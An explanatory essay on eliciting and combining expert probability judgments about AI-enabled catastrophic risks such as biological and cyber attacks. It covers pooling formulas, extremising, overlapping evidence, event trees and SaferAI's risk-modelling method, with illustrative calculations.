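# How to combine judgments of AI risk from experts who each see only part of the threat

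## What does it mean that each expert sees only part of the AI threat?

Expert elicitation is a documented procedure for obtaining numerical judgments, with their uncertainty, from people who know a subject well. Analysts use it when there is too little data for ordinary statistics, in fields from nuclear safety to terrorism studies. It seems well suited to the risks of advanced AI, but Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) judge in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that researchers have not sufficiently explored how it should be used there or what its limits are.

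One reason each expert sees only part of the AI threat is that biosecurity, computer security, machine learning and regulation are separate professions with separate literatures. A large harm from AI would probably involve several of these fields, so an expert in one can be entirely right about that part of the threat and still have little idea how likely the harm is.

### One threat and the people who know parts of it

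A small group that wants to cause an outbreak of disease might turn to an AI system for help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the subject, says the danger depends on the system's abilities, the skill and intent of the people using it, their access to laboratory tools and materials, and the safeguards in their way. No single profession covers all of these. A machine-learning researcher can judge what the system can do and whether tests have revealed its full ability. A biologist who has trained people in the lab can judge how much of the remaining work depends on hands-on skill. Someone in security or intelligence has the best idea of how many such groups exist, and a governance specialist knows whether suppliers follow the rules on screening their customers and what developers must do before they release a model.

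These views can differ widely. According to the same review, AI systems have beaten expert baselines in computer-based tests, but controlled laboratory studies still find that tacit knowledge and physical execution are substantial barriers. A researcher who knew only the test scores would be alarmed, while a biologist who knew only the laboratory studies would be fairly relaxed, even though both had read their evidence correctly.

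Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put the pieces into one formula. For each route to harm, the expected harm in a year is

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the average harm from a success. The difference between this figure with AI assistance and without it is the uplift. A further multiplier covers the way the developer releases the model. It equals 1 for access through a public online interface, falls below 1 when only vetted users get in, and can exceed 1 when anyone may download the model and strip out its safety features.

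An invented example shows how the parts depend on each other. Suppose there is one attempt every ten years (N = 0.1), a success kills 10,000 people, and AI raises the chance of success from 2 per cent to 5 per cent. Expected deaths rise from 20 to 50 a year, an uplift of 30. If the true number of attempts is ten times higher, the uplift is 300, even if the biologist's percentages are right. For cyber attacks, Anterola and colleagues did a similar calculation with illustrative values they chose themselves. For biological attacks, they concluded that there was too little evidence to support any threshold.

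### Probabilities, ranges and scores

The numbers in such a calculation are mostly subjective probabilities, meaning a person's degree of belief in an event, given what they know, on a scale from 0 to 1. A virologist who puts an event at 5 per cent would regard 19 to 1 against it as fair odds. Two people who know different things can give different probabilities for the same event without either having made a mistake.

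For a quantity, such as a number of attacks or a sum of money, analysts usually ask for a range. In a 5/50/95 per cent range, the expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a middle value that is equally likely to be too low or too high, and a high value that the truth has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. Anterola and colleagues, for example, start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the central figure is a median, these three figures form a 5/50/95 range. The top is ten times the bottom, even though cybercrime is the part of the field with the most data.

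A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened, written P(B | A), and the chance that both happen is P(A) × P(B | A). Say a governance specialist thinks that safeguards fail to stop 20 per cent of malicious users, and a biologist thinks that 1 per cent of the users who get past them would succeed. The chance that a randomly chosen malicious user gets past the safeguards and succeeds is then 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.2 per cent. The biologist's estimate has to be for users who get past the safeguards, who are probably more capable than those who don't. A biologist who pictures the average malicious user instead will give too low a figure, and the combined estimate will be too low as well.

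Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about a fifth of the events they give a 20 per cent chance occur, and about nine in ten true values fall inside their 5th-to-95th percentile ranges. An expert can easily achieve this kind of calibration by stating very wide ranges, so analysts also look at informativeness, which is how narrow, and so how useful, the ranges are.

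A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a grade. The best known, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that does not:

- A 70 per cent forecast of an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.
- A 70 per cent forecast of an event that does not happen scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

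Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time. The rule also rewards honesty. If a person believes the probability is p but states q, their expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p, so a person gets their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

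### Three kinds of partial view

Two specialists may hold different evidence on the same question. If a machine-learning researcher and a biologist are asked whether a particular AI system would help an untrained person complete a standard laboratory task, the researcher will think of test results and the biologist will remember students failing. They are estimating the same event, so it makes sense to combine their probabilities with a formula, which is known as pooling. If both moved from 1 per cent to 5 per cent after reading the same report, however, an analyst should count that as one reason for concern rather than two. Missing evidence can matter as much as shared evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that 46 biosecurity and biology experts expected AI to reach a certain level of skill in virology troubleshooting only after 2030, but tests then showed it had already reached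 that level.

In other cases the specialists are answering different questions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) contrasts two reports on AI and biology, one from the US National Academies and one from the research institute RAND, that conveyed very different levels of urgency. The National Academies had concentrated on specialised biological design tools and whether these could produce a pandemic-level pathogen autonomously, which they could not. The two reports gave priority to different parts of the field, so averaging them as if they were rival opinions on one question would produce a number that answers neither report's question. Combining such answers requires a structure that states how each part bears on the final harm and links the parts with conditional probabilities.

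The hardest case is a risk that arises between fields, so nobody asks about it. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, examines the risk from general AI systems that operate specialised biological software on a user's behalf. The experts the Forum consulted thought this combination could reduce the expertise a user needs and raise the maximum possible harm. If an organiser asks a biologist about the biological tools and a machine-learning researcher about the general system, both may answer well, but neither will address the combination. As late as December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum (2024) wrote that there was "minimal threat modeling" on interactions among AI models.

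When a risk estimate omits a pathway to harm, it in effect counts the risk from that pathway as zero. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, argues that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds because they cover only a fraction of the possible scenarios. No pooling rule can correct for missing pathways, so someone has to look for them, for instance through structured brainstorming, in which a facilitator works through prompts and "what if" questions with people from several fields. Published catalogues of AI risks also help, although Ziosi and colleagues relay a warning that such lists may seem more complete than they are.

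These situations can look identical to the organiser. If one expert answers 1 per cent and another 20, the organiser cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the two know different things or understood the question differently. This makes it important whether the estimates are combined by formula or by discussion. With a formula, an analyst collects the estimates separately and applies a fixed rule such as an average. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and no forceful colleague sways the result, but the average is the same whether the experts read the same report or different ones. In a discussion, the experts exchange reasons and may revise their estimates. The biologist learns about the test results, and the group may notice that "success" meant two different things. But a confident speaker may also pull everyone towards a mistake, and the experts' estimates are no longer independent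 once they have talked. Many procedures therefore start with discussion and end with a formula. That order seems right for AI risk, since a formula is only worth applying once it is clear that the experts are answering the same question.

### Who needs a combined number

Developers of the most advanced models need one, at least formally. The European Union's Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and the safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, but the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories.

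The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, commits signatories to modelling each systemic risk with "at least state-of-the-art" methods and to estimating the probability and severity of the harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines risk modelling as laying out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how large that harm is. The chapter lists expert interviews and panels among the ways to gather information, and it lets companies use aggregate forecasts when they estimate how soon their models will reach a higher tier of risk. It gives no instructions for combining what the experts say. Its glossary defines "state of the art" only as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and names no method.

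That leaves a company free to choose and gives a regulator little to judge its choice against. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a policy memo written with researchers at Oxford, lists the questions the Act and the Code leave open, including who must help decide what counts as the state of the art and how to judge between competing claims. It proposes that the wider community of experts should validate methods through peer review, independent reproduction or expert elicitation, and that the EU's AI Office should make the assessment.

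California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as Anterola and colleagues summarise them, define a risk as catastrophic if it could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Outside auditors can also use estimates, because developers word their own thresholds so differently that a third party struggles to tell whether a model has crossed one.

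The European Code accepts answers in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", and there is a reasonable case for them. Ziosi and colleagues note that scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially in comparisons between domains. But a panel of experts from different fields cannot multiply a biologist's "low" by a security specialist's "moderate", or tell whether the two use the scale in the same way. A wide numerical range can express as much uncertainty as a vague adjective, and it can be used in the next step of the calculation.

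### Scarce expertise and missing catastrophes

The simplest remedy for partial views would be to recruit people who see the whole threat, but participants in the 2026 workshop thought such people were hard to find. Jackson and colleagues report that meaningful estimates require both deep domain knowledge and a good enough understanding of AI development, and that specialists with deep domain knowledge are scarce and those who also understand AI development are rarer still. This is the impression of 22 well-placed people, and nobody at the workshop counted the candidates, but it fits the way careers work. An organiser who cannot find one person with both kinds of knowledge must recruit several people and combine their judgments. The shortage may ease, since Jackson and colleagues expect a working understanding of AI systems to spread.

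Experts' partial views would matter less if we could learn from experience whose estimates to trust. An insurer can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and near misses that might stand in for them are poorly documented. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model can't be shown to be valid without testing it against the outcomes it is meant to help avoid.

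A record without catastrophes is, by itself, weak evidence about the risk. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe at 1 per cent a year and another at 0.1 per cent. The first should expect ten years without a catastrophe with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, and the second with 0.999¹⁰, or about 99 per cent. Ten such years would favour the second expert's estimate by a factor of only 1.1, although the two estimates differ tenfold. This calculation also assumes that the ten years are comparable, and AI systems change too quickly for that to be true.

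Data on smaller incidents is a poor substitute for data on large ones. Many databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, so, as Ziosi and colleagues observe, they may over-represent events that drew publicity, and past incidents need not resemble future ones. It is also hard to tell what role AI played. The public systems that track software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI was involved. As more attackers adopt AI, it becomes harder to know what they would have managed without it, and any estimate of uplift needs that baseline.

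Analysts can still check parts of a risk model. They can vary one input and see whether the final figure moves, which shows where an expert's error would change the result most, but not whether the expert is wrong. Randomised trials go further by comparing how novices perform a task with and without access to an AI system. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results with the figure a risk model had assumed for the same step. Such a trial can correct a biologist's or a security specialist's estimate of P, but not an estimate of how many people would make the attempt.

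## What does averaging experts' probabilities assume, and when is it better not to combine them?

Averaging is the simplest way to combine probabilities for the same event. It works well when the experts have seen the same evidence and differ only because of small mistakes in weighing it, which tend to cancel. When the experts hold different evidence, as specialists from different fields do, averaging their probabilities does not combine that evidence, so the result can be badly wrong even if every expert has reasoned correctly.

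### Four formulas

By 1986, there were already enough proposals for combining probabilities to fill an annotated bibliography in Genest and Zidek's review, *Combining Probability Distributions*. Four of them matter most here. Suppose n experts give probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ for one event, and the analyst treats the experts equally.

- The linear pool is the ordinary mean: P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.
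- The logarithmic pool takes a geometric mean for each possible outcome and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For an event that either happens or does not, P = A / (A + B), where A = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) and B is the same expression with 1 − p in place of each p.
- The geometric mean of odds turns each probability into odds, o = p / (1 − p), takes O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and turns the result back into a probability, P = O / (1 + O).
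- The median is the middle answer when the analyst lines them up in order.

An analyst who trusts some experts more can replace the equal weights of 1/n with unequal weights that add up to 1. For a yes-or-no event, the logarithmic pool and the geometric mean of odds give the same answer, because the geometric mean of the probabilities for the event, divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities against it, is the geometric mean of the odds. The two methods differ only when there are three or more outcomes. Forecasters who average log odds are also taking the geometric mean of odds.

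### What each formula keeps and gives up

Theorists compare these rules by proving which ones have the properties a good rule should have. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) surveys the results. The linear pool has two attractive properties. It handles each event separately, so a panel can take its questions one at a time, and a chair cannot shift one answer by adding or dropping other questions. And if all the experts give an event the same probability, the pooled probability is the same too. Aczél and Wagner in 1980 and McConway in 1981 proved that when there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules with both properties.

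This result is awkward for a panel of specialists because it means that an expert must carry the same weight on every topic. Suppose a biologist and a security specialist each estimate what kind of AI-enabled disaster will come first in the next decade. The biologist gives 10 per cent to a biological disaster and 4 per cent to a cyber disaster, while the security specialist gives 2 and 6 per cent. If we take each person's figure for their own field, the chance that the first disaster is one or the other is 10 plus 6, or 16 per cent. But neither expert specializes in that combined chance, and if we average their totals for it, 14 and 8 per cent, we get 11 per cent, so the group has two different probabilities for the same event.

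One option is to pool only the probabilities of the basic events and calculate the rest from them. Dietrich and List (2014) formalise this approach in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*. Specialists may also have no opinion outside their field. Pettigrew (2022) points out that there are far fewer proposals for groups whose members assign probabilities to different sets of propositions, and that those proposals have undesirable features.

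The linear pool can also create a correlation that no expert believes in. Suppose two experts agree that a safeguard failing and an attacker having the necessary skill are independent events. One expert gives each event a 10 per cent chance, and the other gives each 50 per cent. If we average first, each event gets 30 per cent, and multiplying gives a 9 per cent chance of both. If we multiply first, the experts' chances of both are 1 and 25 per cent, which average to 13 per cent. The logarithmic pool gives 6.25 per cent in either order here, although Dietrich and List note that it does not always preserve independence.

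The main argument for the logarithmic pool is that it gives the same answer whether experts pool their probabilities before or after they all update on new evidence, a property called external Bayesianity. Suppose two experts put an event at 1 and 20 per cent, and a report then appears that multiplies the odds by 10. If both experts update first, their probabilities become 9.2 and 71.4 per cent, with a mean of 40 per cent. If the analyst averages first, to get 10.5 per cent, and then updates, the result is 54 per cent. The logarithmic pool gives 33 per cent in either order. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) observe in *Opinion Pooling* that this could matter in assigning blame. If a company board is liable for a harm it thought sufficiently probable, its liability should not depend on whether a court pools the probabilities before or after updating them.

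Christian Genest showed that the only rules that meet two appealing requirements, handling events separately and external Bayesianity, are those that ignore every opinion except one. An analyst who wants to use more than one expert's opinion must therefore give up one of these requirements. For most AI risk questions, I would give up handling events separately. This is easier to accept for a single yes-or-no question, where it has no downside.

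One extreme answer cannot move the median far, but with three or more outcomes, the medians may not add up to 1. If three experts each give 80 per cent to a different outcome and 10 per cent to each of the other two, every outcome has a median of 10 per cent, and the medians add up to only 30 per cent. For a single yes-or-no event and an odd number of experts, the medians for yes and no do add up to 1, and the group gets the same result whether it takes the median before or after updating on new evidence.

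A single extreme answer can distort either mean. The ordinary mean of five answers can never fall below a fifth of the highest, so one alarmed expert can keep it high. A very low answer can sharply reduce the geometric mean of odds, and a single zero makes it zero. If four experts say 1 per cent and a fifth says one in a billion, the ordinary mean is 0.8 per cent, but the geometric mean of odds is 0.04 per cent. Few people could justify a figure of one in a billion about AI, so an analyst who uses the geometric mean should ask anyone who gives such an answer to defend it.

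### Two experts who both say 9.2 per cent

Suppose two experts both start with a 1 per cent probability for some event, which is odds of 1 to 99. Each then finds evidence that multiplies the odds by 10. The odds become 10 to 99, so each expert reports a probability of 10/109, or about 9.2 per cent.

If both experts have read the same report, the second adds no information, and the right combined probability is 9.2 per cent. Suppose instead that the biologist has seen a laboratory study and the machine-learning researcher has seen test results, and that the two findings are independent, meaning that if we knew whether the event would happen, learning one finding would not help us predict the other. The odds should then be multiplied by 10 twice, giving odds of 100 to 99, or a probability of about 50 per cent. If half of each expert's evidence is shared, measured on the logarithmic scale, the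 odds should be multiplied by 10 to the power of 1.5, or about 32, which gives a probability of 24 per cent.

The mean, the median, the logarithmic pool and the geometric mean of odds all give 9.2 per cent in each of these cases because they all preserve unanimity. Preserving unanimity is only right when the experts share their evidence. Dietrich and List make the same point with a panel of climate experts who all say 90 per cent, each based on separate private evidence. The panel as a whole should be more than 90 per cent sure. Elkin and Pettigrew relay a similar case from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor who is 97 per cent confident about a dose learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96 per cent confident. The first doctor should presumably become surer, but any average of the two figures is below 97 per cent.

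For experts with separate evidence, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying probabilities instead of averaging them. In terms of odds, with a shared starting point o₀, the formula for two experts is

O = o₁ × o₂ / o₀

Dividing by the starting odds is necessary because both experts' odds already include them, and they should count only once. Here the correct odds are (10/99) × (10/99) ÷ (1/99), or 100/99. An analyst who forgot to divide would get 100/9,801, or about 1 per cent. That is roughly the starting probability, so the two pieces of evidence for the event would seem to have cancelled out.

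### How much do the experts' evidence overlap?

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016) built a general theory around this problem in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*. They begin with a coin drawn at random from a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see the drawn coin land heads once, so each puts the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. If both forecasters saw the same flip, the best combined answer is still 2/3. If they saw different flips, it is 4/5. The two forecasts are the same in either case, so the analyst has to assume how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

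Their model treats everything relevant to an event as a pool of small items of information, some for the event and some against, and the event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees part of the pool and states the probability that the total is positive, given that part. In the simplest version, every forecaster sees a share δ of the pool, and any two of them have a fraction λ of their information in common. The n forecasters are then worth

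m = n / (1 + (n − 1)λ)

forecasters with no overlap. Ten experts who share half their information with one another are worth only 1.8 independent ones, and however many more the organiser recruits, the figure never reaches 2. This is a good reason to look for a sixth expert in a new field before looking for a sixth virologist.

To combine the forecasts, the model converts each one to x = Φ⁻¹(p) × √(1 − δ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and takes the mean of these values, x̄. The combined probability is

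P = Φ(m x̄ / √(1 − mδ))

Ordinary averaging is the special case of the formula in which the forecasters' information overlaps completely. If two forecasters each see 30 per cent of the pool of information and each give a probability of 70 per cent, the formula gives 70 per cent when their information is identical, 77 per cent when half of it overlaps and 92 per cent when none does.

Even knowing how much the experts' information overlaps is sometimes not enough to combine their probabilities. Suppose two people each see one of two fair coins and estimate the probability that the coins match. Each will say 50 per cent whatever they see, although between them they know the answer. Satopää and colleagues give a more abstract example, in which the forecasts stay the same while the correct combined answer changes. Risks that arise between fields may be like this. A biologist may know that an attack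 needs a particular skill, and a machine-learning researcher may know that a new system supplies it, without either being alarmed by what they know. No formula can recover the answer from their two probabilities, so they have to talk to each other.

### Extremising, and the evidence for it

When experts hold different evidence, the average of their probabilities is usually too close to the starting rate. Extremising addresses this by moving the average further from that rate. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain why this can help in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. First, probabilities can't go below 0 or above 100 per cent. Someone whose considered view is 99 per cent can err down to 80 but not up to 118, so random errors pull the mean towards 50. This doesn't affect the median or, arguably, the mean of the log odds. Second, as in the example above,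 each forecaster is cautious because they know only part of the evidence, but the group knows more than any of its members and so can be more confident.

Much of the evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began in 2011. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events and each year named the top 1 per cent superforecasters. Satopää and colleagues tested their model on 44 superforecasters and 123 questions, such as whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali by a certain date. Between 17 and 34 people answered each question, and 23 of the events happened. The 2014 draft of *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* gives the Brier scores, where lower is better:

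| Rule | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| Giving the overall frequency, 23 in 123, every time | 0.152 |
| Mean of the probabilities | 0.132 |
| Mean of the log odds | 0.128 |
| Partial-information model | 0.123 |

The model did best, but its lead over the ordinary mean was only about 7 per cent, and the test was meant as a simple demonstration. Other studies of the tournament also found that extremising improved averages. But Satopää and colleagues report that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needed little or no extremising, and that averages needed less when forecasters rated their own expertise more highly. Their explanation is that superforecasters knew a lot and worked in groups, so each forecast already reflected most of what the others knew. The same may be true of an AI risk panel after two days of discussion, in which case extremising its average would count the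 evidence twice.

### Why extremising is dangerous for rare events

Most early work on extremising pushed the average away from 50 per cent, towards the nearer end of the scale. For rare events this can be the wrong direction. In the example above, the right correction for independent evidence raises the answer from 9.2 per cent to 50 per cent. A correction of the same strength away from 50 per cent squares the odds and lowers the answer to 1 per cent. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* argues that analysts should measure the shift from the base rate instead. An earlier version, *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), illustrates this with Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10 per cent of days. A 40 per cent forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30 per cent one, even though it is closer to 50 per cent.

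Nobody knows the base rate for an AI catastrophe. Suppose the geometric mean of a panel's odds corresponds to 1 per cent, and the analyst believes the panel's evidence is equivalent to that of two independent experts. If the experts started from 0.1 per cent, the corrected answer is 9.2 per cent. If they started from 5 per cent, it is 0.19 per cent. This almost fifty-fold difference comes entirely from the starting probability, which the organiser probably never asked about. The partial-information model does not help as it stands, because Satopää and colleagues set the starting probability at one half for simplicity and left other values for later work.

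The overlap in experts' information is just as hard to estimate. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops a method for experts whose information is related, and finds that the combined result is quite sensitive to the dependence between them. Satopää and colleagues can estimate overlap from the forecasts themselves by assuming that people with similar information give similar answers, but this similarity is weak evidence when there are only a few experts and one question.

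Forecasters with a long record can avoid some of this by choosing the amount of extremising that would have worked best in the past. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that this gives the analyst an extra number to adjust, and a value that suits one set of questions may not suit another. Making the average more extreme is also not always better. On several public data sets, the method in *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* performed well while making the average less extreme in 18 to 73 per cent of cases. This happened much more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate.

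Tournament scores are also poor evidence about very small probabilities. If an event has a true chance of 1 per cent and a forecaster says 0.1 per cent, the error adds (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, to the expected Brier score. The gap between the best and worst pooling rules in the superforecaster test was 0.009, over a hundred times larger, so a rule could understate every rare risk tenfold and still win a tournament. For AI catastrophes, then, an analyst should not extremise by a standard factor. It is better to ask experts what probability they started from and which evidence moved them, and to show how the answer changes with different assumptions about how much their evidence overlaps.

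### Four experts at 0.1 per cent and one at 20

Another problem is that when experts disagree widely, the result can depend on how their estimates are averaged. Suppose four experts put the chance of some AI-enabled attack at 0.1 per cent and a fifth puts it at 20 per cent. The mean is 4.1 per cent, the median is 0.1 per cent and the geometric mean of odds gives about 0.3 per cent. A company that promises to act above 1 per cent would act if it used the mean, but not if it used either of the other methods.

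There is a case for each. The mean is right if exactly one of the five experts is correct and each is equally likely to be that one, because there is then a one-in-five chance that the probability is 20 per cent. The median is better if the fifth expert has misread the question or misplaced a decimal point. Someone who means 0.1 per cent can err far upwards but hardly at all downwards, because the scale stops at zero, so careless answers tend to inflate the mean. The geometric mean of odds treats the fifth expert's answer as real evidence but stays closer to the other four answers than the mean does.

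Now suppose only the fifth expert knows the relevant field, and the other four gave 0.1 per cent because anyone would start from that figure. They have no evidence to weigh against the fifth expert's, so the right answer is 20 per cent. The mean is too low by a factor of about five and the median by a factor of two hundred. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a similar case in which the head of an intelligence agency sees every report and the officers each see only some. If they all started from the same view, the group can reasonably adopt the head's opinion and ignore the officers' opinions.

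The four may also have evidence of their own. Perhaps everyone started from 1 per cent, and the four have evidence that attackers rarely succeed, while the fifth has separate evidence that they now can. We can then multiply the starting odds by the likelihood ratio for each distinct piece of evidence.

| What lies behind the five answers | Right combined answer |
|---|---|
| All started from 0.1 per cent, and only the fifth has evidence | 20 per cent |
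| All started from 1 per cent, and the four share one piece of evidence | 2.4 per cent |
| All started from 1 per cent, and the four have independent evidence | 0.0024 per cent |

The same five numbers are consistent with a risk of one in five and a risk of about one in 40,000. To settle this, the organiser should ask the fifth expert why they said 20 per cent and put the reasons to the other four, rather than choose a formula. If the four cannot answer those reasons, their numbers deserve little weight. But the only specialist can still be wrong, since people can overrate dangers in the field they think about every day. Some procedures therefore weight experts by their scores on test questions.

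### The case for leaving the estimates apart

Some researchers think analysts combine expert judgments far too readily. In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996), a paper on climate change, David Keith objected that experts often disagree because they have different models of how the world works. The share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. Granger Morgan, who has run expert elicitations on environmental and energy policy for decades, gave similar advice in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2014. He suggested that when experts' views differ greatly, it may be best to work through the consequences of each view and see whether the differences matter to the decision.

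Suppose half of a panel thinks the main obstacle to a biological attack is hands-on laboratory skill, and gives an attempt with AI help a 1 per cent chance of success. The other half thinks the main obstacle is knowledge, which AI now supplies, and says 40 per cent. The mean is 20.5 per cent, which nobody on the panel believes and which follows from neither model. It also hides the disagreement about the main obstacle, which a government would most want to know about. If the first group is right, the government should concentrate on access to laboratories and materials, and if the second is right, on the safeguards in AI systems. A trial with novices might show which group is closer to the truth.

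The usual reply is that whoever makes the decision will weigh the views anyway. Suppose a safeguard is worth adopting if the chance of success is above 10 per cent, and one expert puts that chance at 1 per cent and another at 40 per cent. A minister who adopts the safeguard is acting as if the 40 per cent view deserves a weight of at least 23 per cent, because 0.01 + 0.39 × 0.23 is about 0.10. A minister who rejects it is acting as if the weight is lower. Either minister is weighting the views even if nobody states a number, and an unstated weight is harder to criticise.

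Reporting a range does not fully solve this problem. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss methods that pool opinions of 20 and 40 per cent into the interval from 20 to 40 per cent, which accurately records the disagreement. But the minister still needs a rule for acting on an interval, and a rule such as "prepare for the top of the range" gives all the weight to the most worried expert.

Choosing whether to act implies some weighting of the experts' estimates, at least when the choice depends on a single threshold, but that doesn't mean the analyst should set the weights. How much to trust a minority view about a catastrophe depends partly on who would be harmed by a mistake, and a minister or regulator has a better claim to judge that than the person who compiled the survey. Users may also have different thresholds, since the same estimates could justify a cheap safeguard but not an expensive one.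 If only an average is published, users can't check whether the individual estimates justify the safeguard they are considering.

Showing the spread of estimates is better than averaging them when every estimate leads to the same decision. If a safeguard is worthwhile at any risk above 0.05 per cent, then estimates of 0.1 and 20 per cent both justify it, so the average doesn't matter. Showing the spread is also better when the rival views call for different measures, or when research could settle the dispute before the decision is due. In nuclear safety, analysts try to represent the whole range of informed views.

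A single figure is useful when someone has to compare many risks or check one against a legal threshold. The analyst can run the full calculation once for each expert or model of the world, publish those results, and average only at the end, stating the weights. For expected deaths or losses, the average should be a mean, because expected harm rises in proportion to the probability and a median would leave out a one-in-five chance of disaster.

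## How can the question be divided among specialists and the answers put back together?

An analyst can split the risk into steps, ask each specialist about the steps they know, and combine the answers using the rules of probability. Risk analysts call this decomposition. A biologist, for example, does not have to guess how many attackers there are. But the combined figure also depends on how the steps affect one another and on whether the analyst has left anything out, and no single specialist is in a good position to judge either.

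### Event trees and Bayesian networks

An event tree starts with a triggering event and branches wherever things could go more than one way. Suppose, in an invented example, that a security specialist expects one attempted biological attack every two years, or 0.5 a year. A governance specialist thinks 20 per cent of attempts would get past the safeguards on AI systems. A biologist thinks 2 per cent of those would succeed technically, and an epidemiologist thinks a quarter of the technical successes would cause a large outbreak. The expected number of large outbreaks is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.0005 a year, or one every 2,000 years.

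Each answer after the first applies only to attempts that have got that far. The earlier rule for two events extends to three:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

A fault tree works backwards from the harm to the events that could produce it. If the harm requires all of several events, the analyst multiplies their conditional probabilities. If any one of several independent routes is enough, the chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, so two routes with a 10 per cent chance each give 19 per cent. But an attacker who can try only one route has a 10 per cent chance.

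A Bayesian network can show more complicated links. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and each item has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. If the success of an attack depends on whether the attacker is skilled and whether AI helps, a biologist fills in four probabilities for success, and other people estimate how often attackers are skilled and how often AI helps. These tables soon become too large to fill in, since an item with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so, as Jackson and colleagues note, they cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

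### The SaferAI method

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, developed one of the two leading proposals for modelling AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes it in six steps.

The analysts first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their lists for cybersecurity allow 560 combinations. They drop the implausible ones and favour those that have happened often or in which AI seems likely to help.

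They then break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that each necessary step succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. They keep splitting these until an expert could reasonably estimate each piece. They don't split a step if data already exist on how often it succeeds, and they omit steps an attacker could skip.

The third step is to estimate every factor for a world without AI, using historical rates and case studies, and to have an expert check the estimates. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by falsifying three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This shows that a knowledgeable reviewer can catch planted errors, at least in cybersecurity, but only one person was tested.

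Fourth, the analysts pick a measurable indicator of AI ability for each factor. They mostly use benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) because these are cheap and anyone can rerun them on a new system. Randomised trials of AI assistance would be better evidence, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly.

In the fifth step, experts link the benchmark to the factor. For each of about five tasks of increasing difficulty, they imagine an AI system that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder, and estimate what the factor would be if attackers had that system. The analysts collect these estimates with the IDEA protocol, in which experts discuss their first answers and then revise them.

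The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer randomly draws a value for each factor from the range an expert gave, calculates the resulting harm, and repeats this many times. The output is a spread of possible totals, from which an analyst can read, for example, the chance that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion. In each run the computer takes all its values from the same expert, which preserves that expert's general optimism or pessimism. This order of calculation gave 13 per cent instead of 9 in the earlier example of two experts and two events.

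SaferAI therefore splits the question into factors but has the same people estimate every factor in a model. The organisers look for people who know both AI and the field in question, which suits cybersecurity because such people exist there. Murray and colleagues expect fewer of them in biology, so different specialists would probably have to estimate different factors. The computer could then no longer draw a whole set of values from one person, and the analyst would have to specify how the factors are linked.

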